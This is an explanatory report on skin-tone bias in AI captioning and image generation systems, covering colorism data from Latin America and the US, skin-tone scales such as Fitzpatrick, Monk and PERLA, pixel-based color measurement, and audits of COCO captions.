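# Skin-tone bias in AI image captioning and image generation, and how it shapes depictions of Latino and Afro-descended people

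## What is colorism, and how do captioning and image generation systems work?

A captioning system takes a picture and outputs a written description of it. An image generator does the reverse, producing a picture from a user's written description, called a prompt. Both learn what people look like from very large collections of photographs and the text that accompanies them. Researchers test these systems with audits, in which they run many inputs and compare the outputs across groups of people. Several audits have found differences that follow skin tone. Lighter-skinned people tend to appear as the default, while darker-skinned people are more often left out, given worse labels, or shown in poorer surroundings. These findings matter especially for Latin Americans and people of African descent, because skin tone already affects how people fare within those populations.

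### Colorism and its measured effects

Colorism is unequal treatment of people based on how light or dark their skin is. *Colorism in the United States*, an encyclopedia-style article, credits the novelist Alice Walker with coining the word in 1983 to describe treatment of people of the same race based only on their color. Later writers often use it more broadly. Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026), in *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, apply it to differences both within and across racial groups. The broader sense suits image systems because a generated face has an appearance but no ancestry or recorded race.

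Colorism is unfair treatment based on how light or dark a person's skin is, and it can happen within an ethnic group. For example, a Mexican manager might hire a light-skinned woman of Mexican descent as a receptionist but reject her darker sister because of her skin. Rejecting both sisters for being Mexican would be racism. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Latinos Say Skin Color Impacts Opportunity in America* (2021) surveyed 3,375 Latino adults in the United States and asked each to pick their own skin color from a ten-step chart. Of those who picked one of the six darker colors, 41 percent said another Latino had discriminated against them or treated them unfairly in the past year, compared with 25 percent of those who picked one of the four lighter colors. For unfair treatment by non-Latinos, the figures were 42 and 29 percent. Although these are people's own accounts, and they can't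 be sure why someone treated them badly, the gap between the two groups is wide.

Darker skin is also associated with less schooling and lower income. The largest dataset comes from Latin America and the Caribbean, where interviewers for a regional opinion survey matched each respondent's skin to an eleven-color chart. *How skin tone still shapes inequality in Latin America and the Caribbean* (VoxDev, 2025) summarizes economist L. Guillermo Woo-Mora's analysis of more than 80,000 of these interviews from 25 countries. Each step darker on the chart is associated with about 2.7 percent less household income per person. After accounting for gender, place and the mother's education, people with the darkest skin have 20 percent less income and two fewer years of school than people with the lightest. The pattern also appears among people who call themselves Mestizo (of mixed European and Indigenous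 descent), so differences between racial groups don't fully explain it.

The link between darker skin and lower income is more certain than its exact size. In a 2024 revision of the working paper *Unveiling the Cosmic Race* (2022), Woo-Mora put the income drop at 4 percent per step in skin tone. Interviewers may also see a well-dressed respondent as lighter than a poor one with the same skin tone. Woo-Mora checked for this using Mexican data in which a machine rated skin tone, and darker skin was still associated with less education and less upward mobility.

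*Colorism Revisited* (Bucca, 2024) used two long-running national surveys and put skin color on a five-step scale. Among Hispanics in the United States, skin one step lighter was associated with 20 percent more household income in one survey and 29 percent more in the other. *Looking Through the Shades* (Rosenblum, 2015) found a wage penalty for darker skin among immigrants to the United States and traced it entirely to immigrants from Latin America.

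A dark-skinned person may earn less because employers today prefer lighter applicants, or because employers two generations ago did and the family is still poorer as a result. Abascal and Garcia (2022), in *Pathways to Skin Color Stratification*, found that family background accounts for 29 to 44 percent of the link between skin color and employment, earnings and occupational prestige. Comparing siblings should in principle separate the two explanations, since siblings share a family history but may differ in color, but too few families qualify. One of Bucca's sibling comparisons for Hispanics rests on 36 people, and neither his sibling results nor those of Abascal and Garcia are precise enough to show how much each explanation contributes.

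Bucca also adjusted for the parents' income, education and circumstances, then estimated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to cancel the result. Among Hispanics, the link between skin tone and household income held up well, but the link with personal earnings did not, and the link with college degrees appeared in only one of the two surveys. For Black Americans, he found no clear effect of shade after the adjustment, which he interprets as a penalty for being Black that falls on lighter and darker people alike. The association between skin tone and life chances is therefore solid, but how much of it present-day discrimination causes is still an open question. That question matters less for image systems, because a model trained on photographs can learn the association whatever caused it.

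### Latino, Afro-descended, parda

A Latino is a person of Latin American origin or descent, and can be of any race or skin tone. In the survey data that Woo-Mora used, 45 percent of respondents called themselves Mestizo or Mulato (the second term means mixed European and African descent), 22 percent White, 18 percent Black and 6 percent Indigenous, and skin tones varied widely within each group. In the Pew Research Center survey, 80 percent of Latinos in the United States rated their own skin as one of the four lightest colors, and only 3 percent as one of the four darkest. People may rate themselves as lighter than they are, but even after a generous correction, no single shade of brown would represent this population.

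Afro-descended people are those with African ancestry, including Black people throughout the Americas. Afro-Latinos are both Afro-descended and Latino, such as a Black woman from the Dominican Republic or her son born in New York. A Black man from Chicago with no Latin American family is Afro-descended but not Latino. Statistics often don't show this overlap. Bucca, for example, counted every Hispanic respondent as Hispanic regardless of race. This is a common and defensible choice, but it means his "Black" group contains no Afro-Latinos.

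Census categories make the overlap even harder to follow across countries. According to Woo-Mora, the United States defined race mainly by descent, while Latin American societies relied largely on appearance and shade. Brazil's census reflects the Latin American approach. According to *Censo Demográfico 2022* (2023), a report by the national statistics institute, IBGE, census takers ask one question about "cor ou raça" (color or race) and offer five answers. In 2022, 45.3 percent of Brazilians chose *parda* (brown or mixed), 43.5 percent *branca* (white) and 10.2 percent *preta* (black). About 1 percent chose one of the other two answers, *indígena* and *amarela* (of East Asian origin).

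When IBGE tested the question, people who chose *parda* mostly cited their looks, but some cited mixed ancestry or an official document that already listed them as *parda*. The Brazilian government counts *preta* and *parda* people together as the *negra* population, which a bulletin on gov.br puts at 55.4 percent. That total is larger than the number of people who call themselves black, and it probably includes some people with no African ancestry, because IBGE's test definition of *parda* also covered people of mixed white and Indigenous ancestry.

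US federal forms have no category that corresponds to *parda*. Data Foundation's *Statistical Policy Directive No 15* explains that, under the 1997 federal standard, forms ask about Hispanic or Latino ethnicity in one question and race in another. OMB (2024), the White House office that sets the standard, replaced these with a single question that lists "Hispanic or Latino" with "White", "Black or African American" and four other categories. People may tick as many as apply, so an Afro-Latino person can tick both "Hispanic or Latino" and "Black or African American". New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that the White House had begun a new review of the categories, and according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*, the Census Bureau put off the new format in May 2026. American data in both formats are likely to circulate for some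 time.

Many audits compare a system's output with a population, and the population figure depends on how the census form is designed. In Brazil, for example, IBGE added a message to the 2022 census asking people who chose *amarela* to confirm that they had East Asian origins. The category's share was 0.4 percent, compared with 1.1 percent in 2010.

### From picture to text

A captioning system has two main parts. The first is an image encoder, a neural network that usually cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Those numbers capture shapes, textures and colors, and how the patches fit together. They also contain information about skin tone and race, but it is mixed with everything else rather than stored in separate entries.

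The second part, the text decoder, turns the numbers into words one at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word it could output next, given the picture and the words so far. The probability of a whole caption is the product of these steps:

P(caption | image) = P(word 1 | image) × P(word 2 | word 1, image) × P(word 3 | words 1–2, image) × …

The system picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats until it reaches a marker for the end.

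Developers train a captioning network on pictures paired with captions that people wrote. For each pair, they feed in the picture, look at the probability the network gives to each word of the caption, and adjust the network to raise that probability. After many millions of pairs, the network's captions resemble what people tend to write about such pictures, including what they tend to mention and leave out.

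The last step, choosing a word, can turn a slight difference in probability into a different caption. For a photograph of a woman holding a tray, the decoder might give "woman" a probability of 0.40 and "waitress" 0.38. If darker skin in an otherwise identical photograph changes those figures to 0.38 and 0.40, a system that always picks the most likely word will use "woman" for the first photograph and "waitress" for the second. Other systems draw words at random in proportion to their probabilities. In those systems the difference shows up only over many runs, which is one reason a single pair of captions is weak evidence of bias.

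Most captioning now happens inside vision-language models, which handle images and text together and can describe a picture, label it or answer questions about it. Developers typically connect an image encoder to a large language model, then train the combined system on instructions and human ratings. The output therefore depends on the question as well as the photograph. Maurya and colleagues gave three commercial models a photograph of a face together with a picture of a ten-step skin-tone scale, and asked for a number from 1 to 10. Some queries returned refusals or empty responses, which the researchers had to exclude. An audit of a commercial model covers only the answers the model gives, so the results can mislead if the model refuses more often for one group than for another.

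CLIP, a model used throughout this field, has one encoder for images and one for text. Its developers trained the two together so that a picture and its caption land close together in a shared numerical space, while mismatched pairs land far apart. CLIP doesn't generate text, but it can score how closely each phrase in a list matches a photograph. Auditors use these scores to measure associations, and some image generators use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts.

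### From text to picture

A generator uses a text encoder to turn the prompt into numbers, and an image-making network then produces a matching picture. In Stable Diffusion, the openly available family of generators that many audits use, this network is a diffusion model. During training, the developers add random noise to a photograph, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy version and the caption. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, guided by the prompt. These steps work on a compressed version of the image, which a final network expands into pixels. Some newer generators instead produce an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces words.

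*Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) describes how Stable Diffusion's components changed between versions. Version 1.5 used CLIP's text encoder, had about 860 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and learned from LAION-5B, five billion image-text pairs from the internet. Version 2.1 switched to OpenCLIP, an open counterpart. Stable Diffusion XL uses both encoders and has 2.6 billion parameters. Audits with "Stable Diffusion" in their titles may therefore have tested rather different systems.

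Each run starts from new random noise, so one prompt can produce many different people. The prompt "a photo of a person" does not specify skin tone, so the network determines it. Auditors therefore look at the full range of results for a prompt. Wilson and colleagues, for example, generated 50 images for each one.

Commercial products usually add layers around the image generator. A language model may first rewrite the prompt, expanding "a doctor" into several sentences about clothing, lighting and perhaps ethnicity, often without showing the user the new text. Safety filters may refuse a prompt, or check the finished picture and withhold it. Many current generators are also part of a multimodal chat model, a single system that takes in and produces both text and images. Maurya and colleagues, for example, requested all their portraits from Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's image models through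 chat-style interfaces. A skew in the pictures from such a product could come from the image network, the rewriting or the filter, and an outsider who sees only the prompt and the picture usually cannot tell which. Researchers can run Stable Diffusion without those layers, which makes causes easier to find, but the results are less informative about what most users see.

### Three kinds of harm

Wilson and colleagues use the term "representational harm" for the damage a depiction does by erasing or demeaning a group. Splitting the idea into three parts is useful because each part needs a different measurement.

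An image generator can leave out people with dark skin without any single picture being at fault. If a hundred neutral prompts (prompts that ask for a person without stating race, nationality, gender or skin tone) produce almost nobody with dark skin, only a count across the images reveals the problem. That count must be compared with a benchmark, and a fair share of dark-skinned faces would differ between Brazil, the United States and the world as a whole.

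Systems can also demean or sexualize the people they depict. A captioning system can call a man a criminal for no visible reason, and an image generator can return a woman in her underwear when asked for an ordinary portrait. One such output is enough to do harm. Counting faces would not detect it, so auditors have to rate the content of the captions or images, either by hand or with a classifier.

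The third harm is appearing only as a stereotype. One picture of a Mexican man in a sombrero is unremarkable, but if all fifty pictures of Mexican men show sombreros, they misrepresent Mexico. To detect this, researchers measure how much a system's pictures of a group vary and which settings, clothes and jobs recur. A system can improve on one harm while getting worse on another. Wilson and colleagues tested versions of Stable Diffusion with prompts naming 93 stigmatized identities. Stable Diffusion XL produced darker skin on average than the earlier versions, which would look like progress on a simple count for people those versions left out, but its skin tones were less varied.

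## How is skin tone measured in an image?

To compare how dark or varied two generators' faces are, an auditor needs a skin-tone value for each face. A person or a vision-language model can pick the closest match on a chart, or software can calculate a color from the pixels. People adjust for poor lighting fairly well, but the race they see in a face affects the tone they choose. Software that only reads pixels ignores race, but it can record a shadow as dark skin. Classifiers that predict race or ethnicity can't replace these measurements, because Latinos can have any skin tone.

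### The Fitzpatrick, Monk and PERLA scales

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick designed his scale to predict how patients' skin would react to ultraviolet treatment, not to describe its color. He judged this from their skin, hair, eyes and history of sunburn. Type I skin always burns and never tans, while type VI never burns. According to *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023), the scale began with four types, and Fitzpatrick later added two darker ones to cover people of Asian, Indian and African heritage. The original four types describe white skin, so only two types cover everyone with darker skin.

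Computer-vision researchers adopted the Fitzpatrick scale, most famously in *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis software, but it measures skin color only coarsely. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,750 volunteers to rate their own skin, and also measured it with a colorimeter, a handheld device that lights a small patch of skin and records its color. Measured color and race together explained 30 percent of the variation in the Fitzpatrick ratings, while a similar model explained 57 percent for the Monk scale. On a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), the volunteers' skin ranged only from about 30 to 70. One Fitzpatrick step corresponded to about 15 points on that scale, and one Monk step to about 7.

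Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies colorism, designed the ten-step Monk scale, which Google released in 2022. Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk and several Google researchers, present ten steps as a compromise between six, which they consider too coarse, and the 36 of an older chart, whose neighboring shades annotators may struggle to tell apart. The scale is available as flat color swatches and as shaded spheres, which look more like skin under real light. The team also published MST-E, a set of 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied poses and lighting, to train and test annotators. The photographers took all the pictures of each person within four hours so that a tan could not develop between shots. Monk approved the correct tone for each person, so the reference tones are one expert's judgment, not colorimeter readings.

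The Monk scale fits darker skin better than lighter skin. Cook and colleagues compared each swatch with the measured skin of the people who had chosen it. For tones 1 to 5, the match was worse than on their own ten-color scale, which they had built from 2,517 measured faces. They have an interest in their own scale, but they also point out that Monk's method for choosing the ten colors is not public. The poorer match for lighter tones matters for Latinos because most of those in the Pew Research Center survey placed themselves toward the lighter end of a skin-tone chart.

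The PERLA palette, from the Project on Ethnicity and Race in Latin America, is the eleven-color chart used in the Latin American data on skin tone, income and schooling. According to PERLA's *The Color Palette*, the project took the tones, numbered from 1 (lightest) to 11 (darkest), from internet photographs and tested them in the field. Interviewers rate respondents against the palette without showing it to them. Its main advantage for an audit is that population data are available on the same scale. AmericasBarometer, a regional opinion survey, has used the palette since 2012, so an auditor can compare a generator's "Brazilian" or "Mexican" faces with ratings of real Brazilians and Mexicans. The comparison is rough, because the interviewers met people in person and the auditor sees only images. An auditor using the Fitzpatrick or Monk scale would have to convert between scales before making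 the same comparison.

PERLA also separates lighter tones better, including among Latinos. *Implementing the PERLA Skin Tone Scale in the GSS* (Wells, 2026) gives this as a reason the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of the US population, switched to PERLA. On the survey's previous chart, between a third and a half of all respondents fell into the lightest category.

While preparing the switch, the survey's staff found two versions of PERLA in circulation. The version from a defunct Princeton University website lacks the official chart's fourth color, a tan, and starts with an extra, much paler tone. The survey kept the official eleven colors and added the pale tone as a twelfth. An auditor who copied the Princeton colors would have no swatch for the tan.

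The steps are also uneven. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *How Well Do Contemporary and Historical Skin Color Rating Scales*, found that lightness drops by 15 points between tones 5 and 6 but not between tones 10 and 11. They measured the Princeton version, but tones 5 to 11 are the same in both. Anyone whose skin falls between tones 5 and 6 has to be assigned to one or the other, and an average PERLA score treats all steps as equal. The direction of the numbers also varies. In Balestri (2026), *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, an audit of two commercial generators, higher PERLA values mean lighter skin, so a 9 there is roughly a 3 on the original chart.

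### Calculating a color from pixels

Most pixel-based methods use CIELAB, a color space that the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976. Its L* value measures lightness from 0 to 100, the scale that Cook and colleagues used. a* runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The commission intended equal distances in this space to look roughly equal to the human eye, unlike distances between the red, green and blue values stored in an image file.

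Balestri's measurement of 3,200 generated images shows what the work involves. He ran the lighting correction before the final face detection, but the logic is easier to follow in this order:

1. **Find the face.** A detector locates the faces in the picture, and the software keeps the largest.
2. **Mask the skin.** A second program places 468 landmark points on the face. The mask keeps areas such as the cheeks, nose and forehead, and cuts out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and mouth.
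3. **Correct the lighting.** The software evens out the contrast, then treats the brightest part of the background as white and shifts the colors of the whole picture to match. It ignores the face at this point, because many standard methods assume that a picture averages out to gray. If brown skin fills most of the frame, such a method would treat the brown as a color cast and remove some of it.
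4. **Convert to CIELAB.** Each skin pixel gets an L*, an a* and a b* value.
5. **Summarize the pixels.** A clustering algorithm sorts them into four groups of similar color. The software takes the largest groups until they cover at least 36 percent of the skin, and averages them. Small patches of glare or deep shadow usually drop out.
6. **Map to a scale.** A color-difference formula finds the nearest swatch on each chart.

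In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) sort the skin pixels into five groups and keep the three lightest, which removes beards and shaded areas. They do not correct for lighting, because they want to measure apparent color, the color that a vision system receives. Their method would probably give a lighter reading than Balestri's for a face half in shadow, so L* values from different studies are not directly comparable.

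Wilson and colleagues adopted the method of Thong and colleagues for Stable Diffusion and tried to control the lighting in advance, by asking for "neutral background, daylight" in every prompt. They also discarded images in which skin filled less than 10 percent of the frame. To judge whether a viewer would notice the difference between two skin tones, they used the distance between them in CIELAB, written ΔE. In its simplest form:

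ΔE = √[(difference in L*)² + (difference in a*)² + (difference in b*)²]

For comparison, Cook and colleagues measured an average ΔE of 3.5 between the left and right sides of the same person's face with a colorimeter. When volunteers chose a Monk swatch for their own skin, the ΔE between swatch and skin was above 15 for most of the ten tones.

### Lightness, hue angle and typology angle

Researchers usually report one or more of three values. One is L* on its own. The other two are angles, calculated from the CIELAB values and expressed in degrees:

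hue angle = arctan(b*/a*)

individual typology angle = arctan((L* − 50)/b*)

The hue angle measures where skin color falls between red (0 degrees) and yellow (90 degrees). The individual typology angle, or ITA, combines lightness and yellowness in one number, and higher values mean lighter skin. By convention, skin above 55 degrees is "very light", 41 to 55 "light", 28 to 41 "intermediate", 10 to 28 "tan", −30 to 10 "brown", and anything lower "dark". Researchers who want only two groups often split the scale at 28 degrees, which roughly separates Fitzpatrick types I to III from IV to VI. Face analysis researchers still use both angles, for example in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025).

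In an invented portrait where the skin has an L* of 60 and a b* of 18, the ITA is arctan(10/18), or about 29 degrees, which is "intermediate". If a shadow lowers L* to 55, the ITA becomes arctan(5/18), or about 16 degrees, which is "tan". An audit with two groups would now count the same person as dark-skinned. A real shadow would also reduce b* slightly, to about 17, but that raises the ITA by only one degree. A five-point drop in L* isn't extreme. When Thong and colleagues digitally changed the direction and strength of the light on a face, L* moved by up to 6 points.

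The hue angle hardly moved in the same test because dimmer light shrinks a* and b* in the same proportion, which leaves b*/a* unchanged. Colored light can shift the hue angle because it changes a* and b* unequally. Warm light is a particular problem for ITA, which has b* in its denominator. If a golden filter raises b* from 18 to 24 in the invented portrait and leaves L* at 60, the ITA falls to about 23 degrees and the person is again classified as "tan". Below an L* of 50, a higher b* raises the ITA instead. Skin with an L* of 40 and a b* of 12 has an ITA of about −40 degrees ("dark"), and raising b* to 20 brings it to about −27 ("brown"). The same filter can therefore make light skin measure as darker and dark skin as lighter, which shrinks a real difference between them.

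Thong and colleagues add hue to lightness because people with equally light skin can still differ in color. They measured US studio portraits whose subjects had reported their own ethnicity. Lightness was enough to tell the White and Black subjects apart, but not the others. Latino and White subjects were about equally light and spread widely across red and yellow hues, whereas most Asian subjects were on the yellow side. A dataset of only White and Black faces could cover the full range from light to dark and still leave out many skin colors found in other groups.

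The same paper found this kind of gap in two widely used collections of face photographs, CelebAMask-HQ and FFHQ. Faces with light, reddish skin made up 47 percent of CelebAMask-HQ and 53 percent of FFHQ, while faces with dark, yellowish skin made up 6 and 5 percent. When the researchers altered only the skin color in a portrait, classifiers tended to rate redder faces as smiling more and lighter faces as more feminine.

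They pair hue with L* rather than ITA because ITA and the hue angle both contain b*, so the two tend to move together and are hard to interpret as separate measurements. ITA also leaves out a*, the red-green value, because its inventors developed it to study tanning in white people. Chart ratings record even less about hue. Cook and colleagues found that the largest hue difference among their volunteers, about 45 degrees, shifted a Monk rating by little more than one step.

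### How far annotators agree

Annotators using the Monk scale often choose different tones for the same person, but usually within one step of each other. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), independent annotators rated 1,000 people, 100 for each tone, using ten pages of instructions. Exact agreement was 38.8 percent, and agreement within one step was 88 percent. A one-step disagreement is harmless in an average over hundreds of pictures, but it matters a good deal if the two tones are 5 and 6 and the auditor separates "light" from "dark" between them.

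Part of the disagreement between raters is geographic. Schumann and colleagues first asked five professional photographers in India and five in the United States to rate the same pictures. For Subject 14, the Indian photographers mostly chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but a larger test with trained annotators in Brazil, Ghana, Hungary, India and the Philippines also found systematic differences between countries. Pooling the ratings helped. With five annotators per country, the middle rating was within one step of Monk's own for 18 of the 19 people pictured. The researchers recommend at least ten raters for a difficult image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

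*Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labeled skin tone. Only nine described their procedure in detail, analyzed the uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone. Four used racial terms, such as "Asian-skin", as skin-tone categories.

Barrett and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 165 people in the United States marked the lightest and darkest skin tone that a picture might show. The raters agreed more when they could see a whole face than when they saw only part of one or a patch of skin. That agreement may not make the ratings more accurate. The researchers suspect that a face also gives raters cues about race, and raters who share an assumption about race will agree with each other even when it misleads them.

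Cook and colleagues found evidence that a person's race affects how others rate their skin tone. They showed 1,523 raters photographs of eight people, four Black and four White, taken with three cameras. One camera produced faces about 22 points of L* darker than another, but this changed the average Monk rating by less than a third of a step, so the raters had apparently allowed for the camera. At the same measured lightness, however, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters all placed the Black subjects about two Monk steps darker than the White subjects. The size of the effect could change with a sample of more than eight faces, but its direction is believable because earlier experiments with grayscale faces also found that perceived race changes how light a face looks.

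People's ratings of their own skin have a similar problem. Hispanic volunteers chose a Monk tone about one step darker than White volunteers whose skin had the same measured lightness. Ratings were also 0.7 steps lighter when the chart had a white background instead of a gray one.

### Vision-language models as annotators

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so some auditors now use a vision-language model instead. Maurya and colleagues tested three such models on the MST-E photographs before choosing one to rate their generated portraits. They also recruited human raters through QR codes posted at the Technical University of Munich. About 210 people started the survey and 60 finished it, rating 108 pictures each. The accuracy column in the table groups skin tones as light (Monk 1 to 3), fair (4 to 6) and dark (7 to 10).

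| Annotator | Mean error, in Monk steps | Exact matches | Correct group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 35% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 27% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 19% | 71% |
| Best single human | 1.20 | 37% | 72% |
| Average of 60 humans | 1.46 | 26% | 59% |

GPT-5 mini clearly beat the average volunteer, but this doesn't show that models beat people at this task in general. The volunteers were whoever responded to a QR code, and each was scored individually in the table. Schumann and colleagues used trained annotators and pooled their ratings of the same 19 people, which were off by 0.78 steps on average. The two studies calculated error differently, so their results can't be strictly ranked, but well-organized human raters look at least competitive with the model.

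The bigger limitation is that the benchmark used photographs of real people, while the later audit used generated images. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that generated faces can differ in texture, lighting and realism. A model that does well on photographs could be less accurate on the smooth, glowing skin that some generators produce. Researchers can't check this with a colorimeter, because generated faces have no physical skin to measure.

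A mean error also doesn't show the direction of the errors. Three annotators could each be wrong by exactly one step on every picture, and so all have a mean error of 1, but affect the results differently. If the first is too dark or too light at random, equally often, the errors cancel out over many pictures. If the second is always too dark, the average shifts but the difference between two groups doesn't. If the third rates dark faces too dark and light faces too light, the gap between them grows by two steps. Khan and colleagues found this third pattern in human ratings, which were more extreme at both ends than the measured skin tones. The benchmark figures that Maurya and colleagues report don't show whether GPT-5 mini has the same pattern.

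### When an error cancels out

For a comparison between two groups of pictures, the arithmetic is simple:

measured gap = true gap + (average error in group A − average error in group B)

If the same annotators rate both groups on the same screen, a general tendency to choose lighter tones shifts both averages equally and doesn't change the gap between them. Dim lighting doesn't change the gap either, provided it is equally dim in both groups. Random mistakes don't create a gap on average, but they make a real one harder to detect and make a set of faces look more varied in skin tone than it is.

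Errors in skin-tone ratings become a problem when they vary by group. *Gender, Socioeconomic Status, and Perceptions of Skin Color*, a 2026 conference paper on about 7,000 Mexicans, compared interviewers' ratings with machine readings of the same people's skin. At the same measured tone, interviewers rated richer people as lighter than poorer people, and women as lighter than men. Speaking an Indigenous language was associated with darker ratings, mainly for men. An analyst with only the interviewers' ratings would therefore overestimate the link between light skin and wealth. If GPT-5 mini has the same bias, it would also exaggerate the result of Maurya and colleagues' experiment with income words, since portraits of rich people may show better clothes and grooming.

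Pixel-based methods can produce false differences in skin tone. Balestri found that the women in his generated images had darker measured skin than the men. Looking through the images, he noticed that the women often wore blush, contouring and other warm-toned make-up, while the men more often appeared in flat or cool light. Masking out the lips and eyes doesn't remove the effect of blush, which is on the cheeks. He suggests that make-up and style explain at least part of the difference, but he did not separate their effects from underlying skin color. He also reports that without white balancing, warm color grading, the golden tint common in film and advertising, darkened the raw measurements and made the images seem less dominated by light skin than they were.

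When an auditor sorts faces into categories, the same measurement error on every face can create a false difference between groups. Suppose two groups of 100 portraits each contain 20 dark-skinned people, and the same slight shadow falls on every face. If 30 other people in one group are just above the lightness cut-off for dark skin, and only 5 in the other, the auditor will count 50 percent of the first group as dark-skinned and 25 percent of the second. Reporting the full distribution of L*, or the average L* alongside the percentages, would expose the problem.

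Measurement error distorts comparisons with a real population the most, because the census or survey figures don't share the error. If software rates generated faces one PERLA tone darker than an interviewer would, a generator that makes too many light-skinned Brazilians will seem closer to Brazil's population than it is. Comparing one prompt with another won't reveal the mistake.

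## Do captions differ with the skin tone of the person shown?

Captions differ with skin tone in the systems that researchers have tested most closely. The differences are small, and some come from the photographs or from the people who wrote the training captions. Most of the evidence uses COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each, which developers have used for years to train and compare captioning systems. Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) added skin-tone labels to COCO in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, and later researchers have reused those labels.

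### Who appears in COCO

Zhao and colleagues started with the 40,504 photographs in COCO's 2014 validation set, which developers hold back for testing. They kept only people who appeared large enough to judge, leaving 28,315 people in 15,762 photographs. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labeled each person with a Fitzpatrick skin type from 1 to 6 and a gender, or answered "unsure". To catch careless work, the researchers hid five photographs with known answers in every batch of 50.

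The researchers counted types 1 to 3 as lighter and types 4 to 6 as darker. Of the people shown, 61.0 percent were lighter and 8.1 percent were darker. The workers were unsure or disagreed about the rest. Only 3.6 percent had an agreed type of 5 or 6, less than half of the darker group, so the comparison is largely between light and medium-brown skin. It may miss problems that affect only people with very dark skin.

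A caption describes a whole photograph, so each photograph was given the label of the person who appeared largest in it, unless someone of comparable size belonged to the other group. Photographs labeled as showing lighter-skinned people outnumbered those labeled as showing darker-skinned people by 9.2 to 1. Only 226 photographs, or 1.4 percent, showed darker-skinned women.

About 77 percent of the workers were White. Two workers of different races disagreed by 0.86 Fitzpatrick steps on average, and two of the same race by 0.87, so a more diverse group would probably have produced similar labels. But this comparison can't detect an error that all groups share, such as rating Black faces as darker than White faces of the same measured lightness, a tendency Cook and colleagues found.

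### What people wrote and what the systems wrote

Zhao and colleagues compared six captioning systems, training each one five times on COCO with different random starting points. FC, Att2in and DiscCap were older designs, while Transformer, AoANet and Oscar used the type of neural network behind today's language models.

They first measured accuracy with CIDEr, a score that compares the wording of a generated caption with human captions for the same photograph. Four systems scored between 1.9 and 3.2 points higher on photographs of lighter-skinned people, with overall scores of 94 to 120. SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relationships that the captions mention, showed no clear gap. The systems therefore identified the contents of both groups' photographs about equally well, but their wording was slightly closer to the human captions for lighter-skinned people.

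In the photographs, lighter-skinned people appeared more often indoors, near sinks and potted plants, while darker-skinned people appeared more often outdoors and farther from the center of the frame. The accuracy comparison didn't adjust for these differences, so the gap may partly reflect harder or less typical scenes.

For the remaining tests, the researchers paired photographs of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people in similar scenes. To find the pairs, they covered every person with a flat color and used a neural network to compare what was left. They kept the closest 40 percent of the pairs, 876 photographs in all. With the people hidden, a classifier could not distinguish the two groups.

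Even in this matched set, human-written captions were slightly more positive about lighter-skinned people. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, they averaged 0.073 for lighter-skinned people and 0.059 for darker-skinned people, a statistically significant but very small difference. The systems' gaps were smaller still, between 0.003 and 0.010, mainly because their captions were mostly neutral.

The researchers also trained two classifiers to tell from a caption alone whether the person in the photograph had lighter or darker skin. One used a numerical summary of the caption's meaning, and the other used only which of 100 common words, excluding racial terms, appeared in the caption. The last two columns of the table show their scores, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

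| Captions written by | CIDEr gap, lighter minus darker | Group identified from meaning | Group identified from vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| FC | −0.8 ± 1.8 | 55.8 | 65.9 |
| Att2in | 2.7 ± 0.7 | 55.3 | 62.8 |
| DiscCap | 0.6 ± 0.7 | 52.2 | 63.0 |
| Transformer | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 54.2 | 66.0 |
| AoANet | 1.9 ± 1.6 | 56.3 | 68.0 |
| Oscar | 3.0 ± 1.1 | 54.0 | 64.4 |

Human caption writers seem to have mentioned different things depending on the skin tone of the person shown, and the systems' captions lacked most of that difference. However, the systems' word choice indicated the person's skin-tone group at least as well as the wording of the human captions did. AoANet, for example, tended to use "road" for darker-skinned people and "street" for lighter-skinned people in similar scenes. This is harmless in itself, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a word such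 as "articulate" can carry a different meaning when applied to a Black person.

The vocabulary result is weaker than it looks in the table. AoANet is the only system whose margin of error lies entirely above that of the human captions, and the test set contained just 176 photographs. The matching also ignored gender, because the people were hidden when the photographs were matched. In the full set, men made up 65 percent of the photographs of darker-skinned people but 53 percent of those of lighter-skinned people, and "man", "girl", "boy" and "men" were among the words that best separated the groups. Some of the apparent effect of skin tone could therefore be due to gender.

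Racial terms show a clearer difference, at least in the human captions. Zhao and colleagues estimate that COCO's caption writers mentioned race for 0.54 percent of people who looked Black and 0.03 percent of those who looked white, a ratio of 18 to 1. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also described a person of another race.

Five of the six systems never used a racial term. The rarity of such terms in the training captions doesn't fully explain this. AoANet never used "Japanese", which occurs 69 times in those captions, but it used "soaked" six times, although that word occurs only 61 times. The sixth system, Transformer, produced racial or cultural terms for 14 photographs, including ten for which no human caption contained such a term. It described one of these, a photograph of a crowded farmers' market, as a street scene with "a mexican restaurant". COCO's human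 captions also include racial slurs. None of the systems reproduced them, but the three newer ones did produce other offensive language.
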